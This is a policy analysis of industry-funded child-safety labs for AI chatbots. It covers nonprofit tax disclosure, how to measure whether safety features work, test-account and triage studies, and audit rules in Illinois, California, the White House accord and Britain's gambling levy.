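Unlike private foundations, public charities can generally trade with insiders at a fair price, although the IRS can tax insiders who receive more than they should, and a charity that repeatedly overpays them can lose its exemption. This difference is the main practical argument against making the lab a private foundation if its sponsor will be the first to install its features. It also creates a risk for a lab with one donor, because an agreement to buy computing time from the sponsor could be lawful in year five and break the self-dealing rules in year six.

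### What tax returns show, and when

Most tax-exempt organisations file an annual return called Form 990, and private foundations file a version called Form 990-PF. Both are public and report income, spending, assets, and the pay of directors and senior staff. An attachment called Schedule B lists large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year.

Only private foundations must let the public see the names on that list. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) allow public charities to withhold donors' names and addresses from the public but not from the IRS. Trade associations need only keep the names in their own records. In all cases the size of each listed gift is public, unless it would clearly identify the donor. A reader might therefore learn that one unnamed donor supplied 95 per cent of a lab's income.

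Anyone can ask to see an organisation's application for tax exemption. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, donors named in it do not have the protection that can apply to donors named in returns. For a lab founded by one company, the application may contain more information about the original funding than any later return.

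Returns appear late because an organisation has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file, and an automatic extension adds six more. Siviq's *Tm Forum* describes an ordinary case, in which a trade association filed on 3 February 2025 for the year ending 31 March 2024. Any money it received in April 2023 therefore appeared in a return about 22 months later. If Character.AI had incorporated its lab in November 2025 and chosen a financial year ending in October, the first return could have arrived as late as September 2027, almost two years after the company announced the lab.

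The figures can also make a lab look more financially secure than it is. Under accrual accounting, a lab records the present value of a multi-year grant when the donor promises it. If a sponsor pledged $12 million over four years and paid the first $3 million, the lab's return for that year could show nearly $12 million in contributions. If the sponsor later defaulted, the lab would deduct the loss only in a later return.

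Donated computing and seconded staff create the opposite problem. The IRS tells charities to exclude donated services and the free use of equipment or facilities from the contributions they report for the support test. Suppose Brightvale gives its lab $1 million in cash, $1.5 million of computing time and five engineers whose salaries cost $1 million. The lab would report only $1 million of the $3.5 million Brightvale had contributed. If other donors gave another $1 million in cash, Brightvale would appear to provide half of the lab's support when it provided 78 per cent.

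A lab also does not have to attach its funding agreement to these returns, so readers cannot learn from them whether the sponsor can stop paying at thirty days' notice, hold back a paper or refuse access to data.

### A one-page funding disclosure

A lab can fill these gaps with a single page, which it should publish within 60 days of the end of each year and update whenever a major term changes. The page would give:

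1. The lab's legal form, its host charity if it has one, and links to its latest tax return and accounts.
2. Every funder that supplied at least 5 per cent of the year's income, with the amount paid, its share of the total and any sum promised but not yet paid.
3. The estimated value of donated computing, data and staff time from each of those funders.
4. The date when each commitment ends, the notice a funder must give to stop paying, and how many months the lab could run on its reserves.
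5. Who appoints and removes the directors, and which directors and senior staff have recently worked for a funder or own shares in one.
6. Any right a funder has to choose projects, see results early, remove material or delay publication, and how often it used that right during the year.
7. Which funders use the lab's features or make products that it tests.

Brightvale's lab would have to disclose its sponsor's control over its budget, board and papers. The company could still call the lab independent, but readers could quickly check that claim against the disclosure.

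The 5 per cent threshold protects the privacy of small donors. Larger donors may object that publishing the amounts reveals their plans or invites requests from other charities. These concerns are reasonable for a private individual but weaker for a company whose products the lab's work affects. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from OpenAI employees and from Anthropic employees, so an evaluator can disclose such figures and still raise money.

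Three existing bodies show how much of the page's information organisations already publish. The answers below come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's website and launch statement, and an interview with its head; ROOST's website and launch coverage; and the Frontier Model Forum's tax data and announcements about the AI Safety Fund.

| Disclosure | Youth AI Safety Institute | ROOST | Frontier Model Forum |
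|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Operates under Common Sense Media | Non-profit, exact tax status not stated | 501(c)(6) trade association |
| Main funders | Eight philanthropic and three industry funders named | Founding funders named | Donors to the AI Safety Fund named |
| Amount from each | Not stated; annual budget of $20 million | Not stated; about $28 million in total | Not stated; fund of more than $10 million |
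| Donated computing and staff | Not stated | Included in one total, without a separate value | Not stated |
| End date and notice | Not stated | Money raised for the first four years, notice not stated | Not stated |
| Who appoints directors | Not stated | Not stated, though directors are named | Not stated, though members can vote |
| Funders' rights over results | Companies have no say in tests or publication | Not stated | Not stated |
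| Funders affected by the work | Some make products it tests | Discord uses its software | Member companies develop the AI models concerned |

The institute gives the clearest answer on editorial control. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), Bruce Reed, Common Sense Media's head of AI, says the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the institute publishes. But the institute doesn't disclose how much each funder gives, which matters with a budget of $20 million a year. Anthropic could be providing $200,000 of that or $10 million, and the institute would risk far more by giving Claude a bad rating if it were $10 million. The institute's website says its funders "include" the eleven listed, so there may be others.

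ROOST's home page, *Safety for Everyone*, is less informative than its launch coverage. It lists Google, OpenAI and Roblox among its partners, alongside Wikimedia and other non-profits, without showing which partners give money and which contribute only advice or code.

The forum's return gives details that the other two bodies' websites do not. In what appears to be its first year, the forum had revenue of about $2 million and spent about $1 million. According to Siviq, it spent $165,105 on advertising, roughly 16 per cent of its spending, and others still owed it $500,000 at the end of the year. The law required the forum to report these figures, but not the names of the companies that paid.

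All three bodies leave out how much each funder gave, which is probably the most useful figure they could disclose. Some may have agreed to keep it confidential, and a lab that has signed such a clause cannot publish it without the funder's consent. A new lab should therefore settle the wording of the disclosure before it signs the funding agreement, and make publication one of the agreement's terms.

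## How can anyone tell whether the lab makes products safer?

The strongest evidence would be a comparison showing that fewer users come to harm with the lab's feature than without it. Researchers have made very few such comparisons for online safety features of any kind. Most public claims rely on less direct evidence, such as a classifier's test score or the number of companies that have installed it. Independent testers have repeatedly found features that fail in the live product.

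### From research to fewer people harmed

A lab's work passes through several stages before it protects anyone, and each stage needs its own measure. Researchers find a method that works, engineers turn it into software, companies install it, the software runs correctly on real conversations, and the people it reaches are harmed less as a result.

| Stage | Measure for a crisis alert | How the next stage can still fail |
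|---|---|---|
| Research | Share of at-risk conversations the method detects in new test data | The method is too slow or costly for live chats |
| Working feature | The same share, using software that other engineers can install | No company installs it |
| Adoption | Share of users whose conversations the alert covers | The company sets it to respond only to extreme cases |
| Correct operation | Missed cases, false alarms and response times in the live product | Users ignore the help or move to another app |
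| Fewer people harmed | Rate of self-harm among users with the alert, compared with similar users without it | This is the goal |

Losses at each step multiply, so a tool with a high detection rate may still help few people. In a hypothetical example, an alert detects 90 per cent of users at risk, but the companies that install it have only half of all such users. It correctly displays a helpline number in 80 per cent of the cases it detects, and 30 per cent of the people who see the number contact the helpline. Only about 11 per cent of all users at risk reach the helpline, although the lab could truthfully advertise a 90 per cent detection rate.

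Companies can also leave a working capability unused. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The researchers wrote messages that children aged 5 to 11 might send, then asked each chatbot to estimate the user's age. The chatbots were right 93 to 99 per cent of the time when the messages gave an age, birthday or school year. With only indirect clues, accuracy rose from 19 to 42 per cent as the conversation went on. None of the chatbots blocked the supposed child, although the companies' policies barred under-13s (Google made an exception for accounts that parents supervise). The researchers built a demonstration chatbot with an age gate, which suggests that the main obstacle was not technical, at least for children who state their age.

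Parental controls often fail because parents don't use them. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites reports that fewer than 1 per cent of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10 per cent of teen accounts had supervision turned on by the end of 2022.

There is even less evidence about the last stage. The California paper also cites a 2023 review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, who found only one study that compared children's online experiences before and after parents used controls. That study reported no effect. Most of the research asked parents for their impressions instead. ROOST's published figures, such as Bluesky's daily enforcement actions, likewise measure adoption and operation rather than harm.

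### What a 90 per cent detection rate means for a million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with one million weekly users would have 1,500 such people. The crisis classifier in the first section's example caught 90 per cent of people in distress and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. Here it would raise 11,335 alerts a week, of which 1,350, or about 12 per cent, would be correct. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company's staff would need about 945 hours a week, or 24 people working full-time.

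Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score a conversation needs to trigger an alert, but the classifier then misses more people in danger. The strict and sensitive settings below illustrate this trade-off with invented error rates.

| Setting | At-risk users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Alerts a week | Alerts that are right | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 3,047 | 34% | 450 |
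| Middle | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 12% | 150 |
| Sensitive | 97% | 5% | 51,380 | 3% | 45 |

The best setting depends on what the alert does. If it only displays a helpline number, a false alarm briefly irritates the user, and the company can tolerate many. But a message to a parent can reveal something a child wanted to keep private. Human reviewers can stop most mistaken messages, but they never see the 150 users the classifier missed.

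A sensitive setting may also change what teenagers tell the chatbot. The California paper cites a British regulator's finding that 40 per cent of teenagers had taken steps to evade parental supervision. If teenagers learn which words alert their parents, some will probably avoid those words, and the number of alerts will fall even though teenagers are no less distressed.

A test on balanced data would hide most of the false alarms. If a lab tested the same classifier on 1,500 people at risk and 1,500 others, the classifier would raise 1,350 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Its error rates are the same on the live service, but only one user in 667 there is at risk. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99.85 per cent of the million users. A lab should report the detection rate and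 the false-alarm rate separately, and say how common the danger is on the platform that will use the classifier.

That last figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change its estimates, and a role-play companion app may attract different users from ChatGPT. If the true rate were 0.05 per cent, only about 4 per cent of the alerts in the middle setting would be right.

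Missed cases are hard to count because nobody receives an alert about them. In the example, the classifier did not flag 988,665 users, and 150 of them, or about one in 6,600, were missed cases. Reviewers picking users at random would have to read the conversations of about 66,000 people to find ten. They could search more efficiently by focusing on conversations that scored just below the threshold, but strangers would still be reading the private messages of people who were mostly in no danger. Removing names helps only partly, since a long confession can identify its author even without a name.

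OpenAI's own tests are limited in a different way, because the company deliberately fills them with difficult conversations and says the error rates do not represent average use. On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grading found that an updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. This is a reasonable way to compare two versions, but it measures the chatbot's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard for a good reply is also open to dispute.

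### Comparing users with and without the feature

Character.AI began its age check with US accounts in November 2025, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025). A staged rollout like this temporarily creates a comparison group. Researchers could have examined whether teenagers' behaviour on the app changed more in the United States than elsewhere over the same weeks.

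Countries also differ in school holidays, news coverage and much else, so a company would learn more by releasing a feature first to randomly chosen accounts. Apart from the feature, those accounts would differ from the rest only by chance.

Serious harm is rare, so a study needs large groups to detect a change in it. Suppose one user in 1,000 needs hospital treatment for self-harm over three months, and a crisis alert prevents a fifth of those cases. A study would need about 350,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. A small lab could not recruit that many people without a company's help. With fewer users, it could study something more common, such as how many people contact a helpline, but more calls would not necessarily mean less self-harm.

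The main ethical objection is that the comparison group has to wait for a feature that might save lives. The delay is easier to justify if the company could not release the feature to everyone at once anyway, or if experts disagree about whether it helps. A committee independent of the sponsor should be able to end the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. The lab could also compare two versions of an alert, so that every user has some protection.

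Privacy limits what such a trial can measure. A chatbot company does not know which of its users go to hospital, so researchers would need users' consent to survey them or obtain their health records. Minors often need a parent's consent as well, which would exclude many teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their families.

Comparison is harder when a protection covers everyone at once. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab are following more than 4,000 children, and a parent of each, for two years. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports that account ownership among under-16s fell by more than 10 per cent in the first three months.

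The law applied to every child under 16 in Australia from the same day, so there was no exempt group of that age to compare them with. Researchers could compare them with 16-year-olds or with children in a similar country, but other differences between the groups might explain the result. Families also have to share information about a child's life for two years, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

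### Hidden test accounts

In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee who became a whistleblower, tested Instagram's protections for teenagers with researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy. They set up accounts that posed as teenagers, supervising parents and adult strangers. Of the 53 safety features listed on Meta's website, they tested 47. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) gives the results:

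- They rated 30 features red, meaning that the feature was no longer available or a tester could get around it in less than three minutes.
- They rated nine yellow, because these worked but had serious limitations.
- They rated eight green, because these worked as Meta described.

In March, testers found that an adult's account could message a teenager who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appeared to have fixed this by the second round of tests in June and July. The testers needed both rounds to find the fault and the apparent fix, so a lab should repeat its tests after a feature's release.

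Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The overall score needs some caution. Meta's list consisted of press announcements, some for tools it had since dropped, and a discontinued reminder to take a break counted as much as a faulty block on messages from strangers. A tool that reduced harm without preventing it could earn yellow at best. Fairplay also campaigns for a law that Meta has lobbied against. But the testers recorded their screens, so the individual failures are better evidence than the overall score.

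Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, later led a similar test of 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, 51 failed. Nine never appeared, 34 did not work or were trivially easy to get around, and eight worked but were too hard for a child to find or set up. On Instagram, 20 of 29 features failed, which is close to the rate Béjar's team found. But the two studies used similar methods, so any flaw in the method would affect both.

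The successes were mostly protections that required nothing of the child. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private from the start, for example, and TikTok's version for under-13s has no comments or messages. A lab could likewise design protections that are on by default.

TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed the features worked as intended. YouTube cited a finding that 84 per cent of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. Parents can feel confident about a feature that does not work, so YouTube's figure does not show that the test results were wrong.

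Test accounts can show how a protection fails, but not how often children come to harm. Fairplay's report acknowledges this limit and recommends large user surveys to measure harm. Testers also deceive the company and may break its terms of use. They must avoid contact with real children, and they cannot ask for illegal material to see whether a filter stops it. An account that imitates a suicidal teenager could take reviewers' time away from a real teenager in crisis or lead someone to call the police. The lab could tell one senior person at the sponsor about the tests in advance, so that this person could call off an emergency response without alerting the product team.

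### Tests of age checks

Age checks in Australia show how a technology can succeed in a trial and then go largely unused. In 2024 and 2025, the testing firm KJR ran a government trial of age-assurance tools with more than 1,000 Australians and concluded that the tools could work if companies chose and installed them carefully. After the ban on social media for under-16s began, KJR opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving the user's age as 16. None of the nine asked for proof of age, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*. The tenth, the live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without it.

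The test shows less than the headline implies, because a 16-year-old may legally hold an account. A child could probably sign up by claiming to be 16, but the test does not show whether the platforms would later notice a real 14-year-old from the account's activity.

eSafety reported that three months after the ban, most under-16s who had accounts before it had kept them or opened new ones, and that the main reason given was the platforms' failure to check ages effectively. Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line* reports that a trade body for companies that sell age checks argued that age assurance "has barely been tried". The trade body's members would profit from more checks, but eSafety's findings support its argument.

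Another weakness of methods that infer age from behaviour is that they work only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while, as Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) points out. Ofcom, the British regulator, therefore considers them unsuitable for enforcing a minimum age. They may still be useful for choosing an existing user's settings, which is how OpenAI uses its age model.

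OpenAI's age-detection model mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the model had classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so the same error rate across all of them would put 12 million in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were placed in the teenage version and worried that proving their age would compromise their privacy. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, as with the crisis alert.

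### Tests of chatbots, and an attempt to repeat one

In November 2025 Common Sense Media, which now runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that used teenagers' accounts where available. The chatbots missed clear signs of distress that the testers had scattered through a conversation, and often focused on physical health instead. Meta said the test predated important updates, according to Education Week (2025), and another company objected that it left out safeguards such as crisis hotlines and notifications to parents. Both objections are plausible, and testers can address them by repeating the test on the current version and by testing the whole product, including the messages that reach parents.

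Clinicians have since built similar tests from longer conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one by the company Mpathic, in which licensed clinicians wrote scenarios with obvious and subtle signs of risk.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined a crisis feature already in use in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people on how urgently to seek care. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and sent each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions. It appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a specific method than for those who had not. For one patient, it appeared all 16 times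 when the message described only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

The same study drew more attention for its finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of medical emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency. The researchers also made the chatbot choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department), and did not let it ask questions.

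*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other AI models on the original study's cases in several formats. With the original wording and instructions, the models underrated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17 per cent of responses. The rate was 50 per cent when the models could answer freely about cases rewritten in a patient's words, and 21 per cent when they had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter. In every free answer that counted as a failure, the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed one level below an emergency.

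These results show that a test's format can triple the apparent error rate on the same cases. The team could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work, so the results do not refute the original figure for the product or provide evidence about the crisis banner.

A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to which answers a person should check. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 psychiatric emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent than they were, each time reporting high confidence. A company that sent only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would have missed all 23.

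Outsiders can repeat a lab's tests only if it releases the test conversations, the scoring rules and the exact version of the feature. But engineers can train a classifier on published conversations, which raises its score without making it better at recognising new cases. The lab could publish half of the conversations and give the rest to an outside tester who keeps them secret. Real users' conversations are usually too private to include in either half, so clinicians have to write most of the examples. A classifier that does well on these may do worse on conversations with real distressed 15-year-olds.

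## Can such a lab stand in for outside audits or legal duties?

A company-founded lab cannot replace an outside audit or a legal duty, because it has no power over its sponsor and usually depends on the sponsor's money. It can make a law easier to follow by building the tools companies need. Illinois's audit law and the White House's agreement with AI companies cover only very large firms, and neither would have applied to Character.AI. California's laws on companion chatbots do cover companies like Character.AI.

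### Voluntary work and enforceable duties

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties. The advocacy group published it on 30 November, seven weeks after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, and a company can quietly withdraw a voluntary safety feature that no longer suits its business. The group cites a finding that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

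It wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Companies would have to apply it when they design, develop and run a chatbot that minors might use. They would also have to evaluate the chatbot's safety for minors and publish the results.

The first argument for voluntary labs is that they can start work without waiting for a legislature. ROOST released an early version of Osprey eight months after launching, whereas Illinois's audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. But California's first companion-chatbot law took effect only 11 weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. Character.AI announced its lab during those 11 weeks, and the public had seen no work from it a year later.

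Legislators can also delay action by waiting for research to settle every question. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a state legislative commission, draws this lesson from social media. It concludes that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, that scientific evidence alone could not produce timely solutions, and that a lack of public data delayed action. It recommends legislation even though the evidence on chatbots is still developing.

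Labs have a stronger claim to technical knowledge. California's newest chatbot law requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but someone has to decide how sensitive the detector should be. With error rates like those in the last section's example, about seven alerts in eight would be false. A lab could measure these errors and suggest a workable standard. But a regulator could hire the same experts, or require companies to publish their error rates.

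Companies also know their products best, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that they have strong incentives to keep people using those products. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A company's engineers may understand how such a feature works and still be the wrong people to decide whether teenagers should have it.

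Either a company-founded lab or an outside auditor could have better access to data. A sponsor may be more willing to share private conversations with a lab it trusts than with a government, but it can also withdraw permission. A law can give auditors a right to see what they need, but they may still face confidentiality rules, and a company with something to hide has more reason to dispute each request.

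Companies anywhere can use open-source safety tools, even where a state cannot enforce its laws. But companies can also ignore the tools, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, by the group's policy director, Nonnecke, argues that a federal duty would let companies compete on equal terms. A small app run from abroad could still be beyond the reach of American courts.

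The group's evidence against voluntary pledges is less decisive than it looks, because legal duties can fail too, as Australia's social media ban and Gujarat's compulsory audits did. Legal duties work only if someone checks compliance and can punish breaches.

One of the group's examples also supports the case for voluntary testing. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", finding that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Because the OpenAI Foundation helps to fund Common Sense Media's testing institute, the rating is better evidence of the institute's independence than its criticism of Character.AI is. But it is only one rating, and it did not oblige OpenAI to change anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks OpenAI could probably have caught the problem before release if the law had required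 a risk assessment. That is plausible, but depends on how demanding the assessment would have been.

A duty enforced through lawsuits has two further weaknesses. First, it is unsettled whether Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, also protects chatbot companies. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says it does not, but acknowledges that others disagree. Second, a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been harmed, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. Evaluations before release avoid both problems if a regulator can enforce them.

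Some critics of strict design rules prefer laws that give parents easy-to-use controls. ITIF, a technology think tank, recommends such laws in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. These laws would preserve more choice, but few parents use the monitoring tools that platforms already offer.

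### What Illinois, the White House and California require

| Rule | Companies covered | Outside check | Test of the auditor's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Annual audit from 2028 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay does not depend on the result |
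| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Each company hires an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | None reported |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Annual reports to the state from July 2027, but no audit | Not applicable |
| California's SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots used by children | Independent audits in drafts of the bill | Drafts left the standards to the state attorney general |

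Illinois has the most detailed audit rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether they are following the plan. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who carried it out.

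These terms would probably disqualify Brightvale's lab from auditing Brightvale, since the company provides the lab's whole budget. But the Act does not define "financial interest", so a court may have to decide whether a smaller grant counts. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and the audit section does not limit how many years the same firm can serve.

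Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. It would have little effect on a larger company, although a published finding that the company had broken the law could drive customers away.

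The Act would have done little for Character.AI's users. At the rate of its best month, the company would earn about $64 million a year, one-eighth of the Act's revenue threshold. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that worsened the distress of many teenagers in separate conversations would probably fall outside this definition.

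The White House accord is weaker because it is voluntary. President Donald Trump and six companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems. Mascellino does not mention children or companion chatbots.

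It also does not define "independent". A company could presumably choose an evaluator it already works with, such as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and nothing in the reported terms would stop it from choosing a body it had founded. Each company must hire its auditor by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract. The companies also aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

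California's rules are the closest to Character.AI's business. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes SB 243, in force since January 2026, as covering AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user across multiple conversations. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. Someone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. The California Legislature's *SB243* also requires operators to report on their protocols each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

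An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits, with a summary on the company's website, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. The legislature removed that requirement before the bill became law. As enacted, the law requires companies to report to the state on their protocols, but it does not require an outside auditor to check whether the protocols work.

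Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on how to do it. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents. Companies that fail to act can face legal liability.

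Drafts of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* also brought back the audits, defining a child safety audit as an independent third party's assessment of the controls a company needs to comply. In one draft, the attorney general had until January 2028 to write rules on who could serve as an auditor and what made them independent. The reports would have been confidential, but the attorney general could have shared them with qualified child safety researchers, who might have included a lab's staff. In another draft, the lead auditor had to certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could obtain a report only for cause. Legislators amended the bill again on 28 August, so the signed law may differ from these drafts.

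A lab could help with much of the technical work these rules require, but the company would remain responsible for complying. If a crisis alert built by the lab failed, an injured user's claim under SB 243 would be against the chatbot's operator. The lab also cannot fine the operator or give an injured family the right to sue.

### What Britain's gambling levy changed

Britain has replaced the gambling industry's voluntary funding of work on gambling harm with a compulsory charge. Previously, gambling companies' licences required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but no rule set the amount. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment, research and public campaigns.

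Critics objected to how little companies gave and to GambleAware's dependence on the industry. The government complained that some companies gave as little as £1 a year. NHS England, which runs the health service there, announced in 2022 that it would stop taking the charity's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable with industry-funded treatment. Other critics argued that the charity's campaigns focused on gamblers' self-control and too little on harmful products. GambleAware denied that the industry influenced its work and supported a compulsory levy.

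The levy began in April 2025 under the Gambling Levy Regulations. Companies pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. Online casinos and bookmakers pay 1.1 per cent, while betting shops and land-based casinos pay 0.5 per cent. Ministers expected it to raise about £100 million a year.

The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the money, and public bodies decide how to spend it. Half goes to treatment through NHS England and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales. Another 30 per cent goes to prevention, led in England by the government's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities. The remaining 20 per cent goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. GambleAware lost its main role and announced in July 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026.

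A similar levy on AI companies would solve several problems of a company-founded lab. No company could stop paying after an unwelcome report, or use the research while leaving a rival to pay for it. A public research funder could choose the projects, including studies of product design that no company wanted to support. If one company went bankrupt, the others would keep paying.

At 1.1 per cent of revenue, Character.AI would have owed about $700,000 a year if every month had matched its best one. That is less than a quarter of the $3 million cost of the lab in the funding example. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $110 million. Most of the money would therefore come from a few large developers, and legislators would have to decide whether those companies should pay for research on companion apps they do not run.

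A levy would not give researchers access to conversations or make a company install a safety feature. Like any industry-wide pool, the fund would shrink if AI revenue fell. Researchers would also depend on the government, which might avoid subjects that embarrassed it or favour projects that suited its plans for the industry. Switching to a levy could also disrupt useful work. Organisations that had relied on GambleAware's grants, for example, had to find other funders.

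Illinois already has a small charge of this kind. Levi and colleagues report that the state can divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers. The charge doesn't fund research, but a state could collect a research levy from the same companies in the same way.

### When a lab helps regulation, and when it can delay it

A lab is most useful when the law requires something that companies lack the means to do. ROOST's Coop, for example, helps small platforms file the child-abuse reports that US law requires. A lab could do the same for California's parent alerts by building a classifier, publishing its error rates and helping small companies install it.

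A company that supports a safety organisation may also support legislation. OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a California ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that would have required independent audits and sent the reports to the state. They halted the effort in favour of legislation, and OpenAI later supported SB 1119. In April 2026, however, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while calling it "an important step in the right direction".

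The Council for Tobacco Research is the clearest case of industry-funded research used against regulation. Britain's gambling donations are a more ambiguous example. The Gambling Act of 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it for almost 20 years. During that time, companies' donations paid for treatment but also made a levy seem less urgent, although nobody can show that ministers would have acted sooner without them.

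The White House accord could similarly ease public pressure on politicians before any auditor has finished work. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll taken shortly before the signing in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

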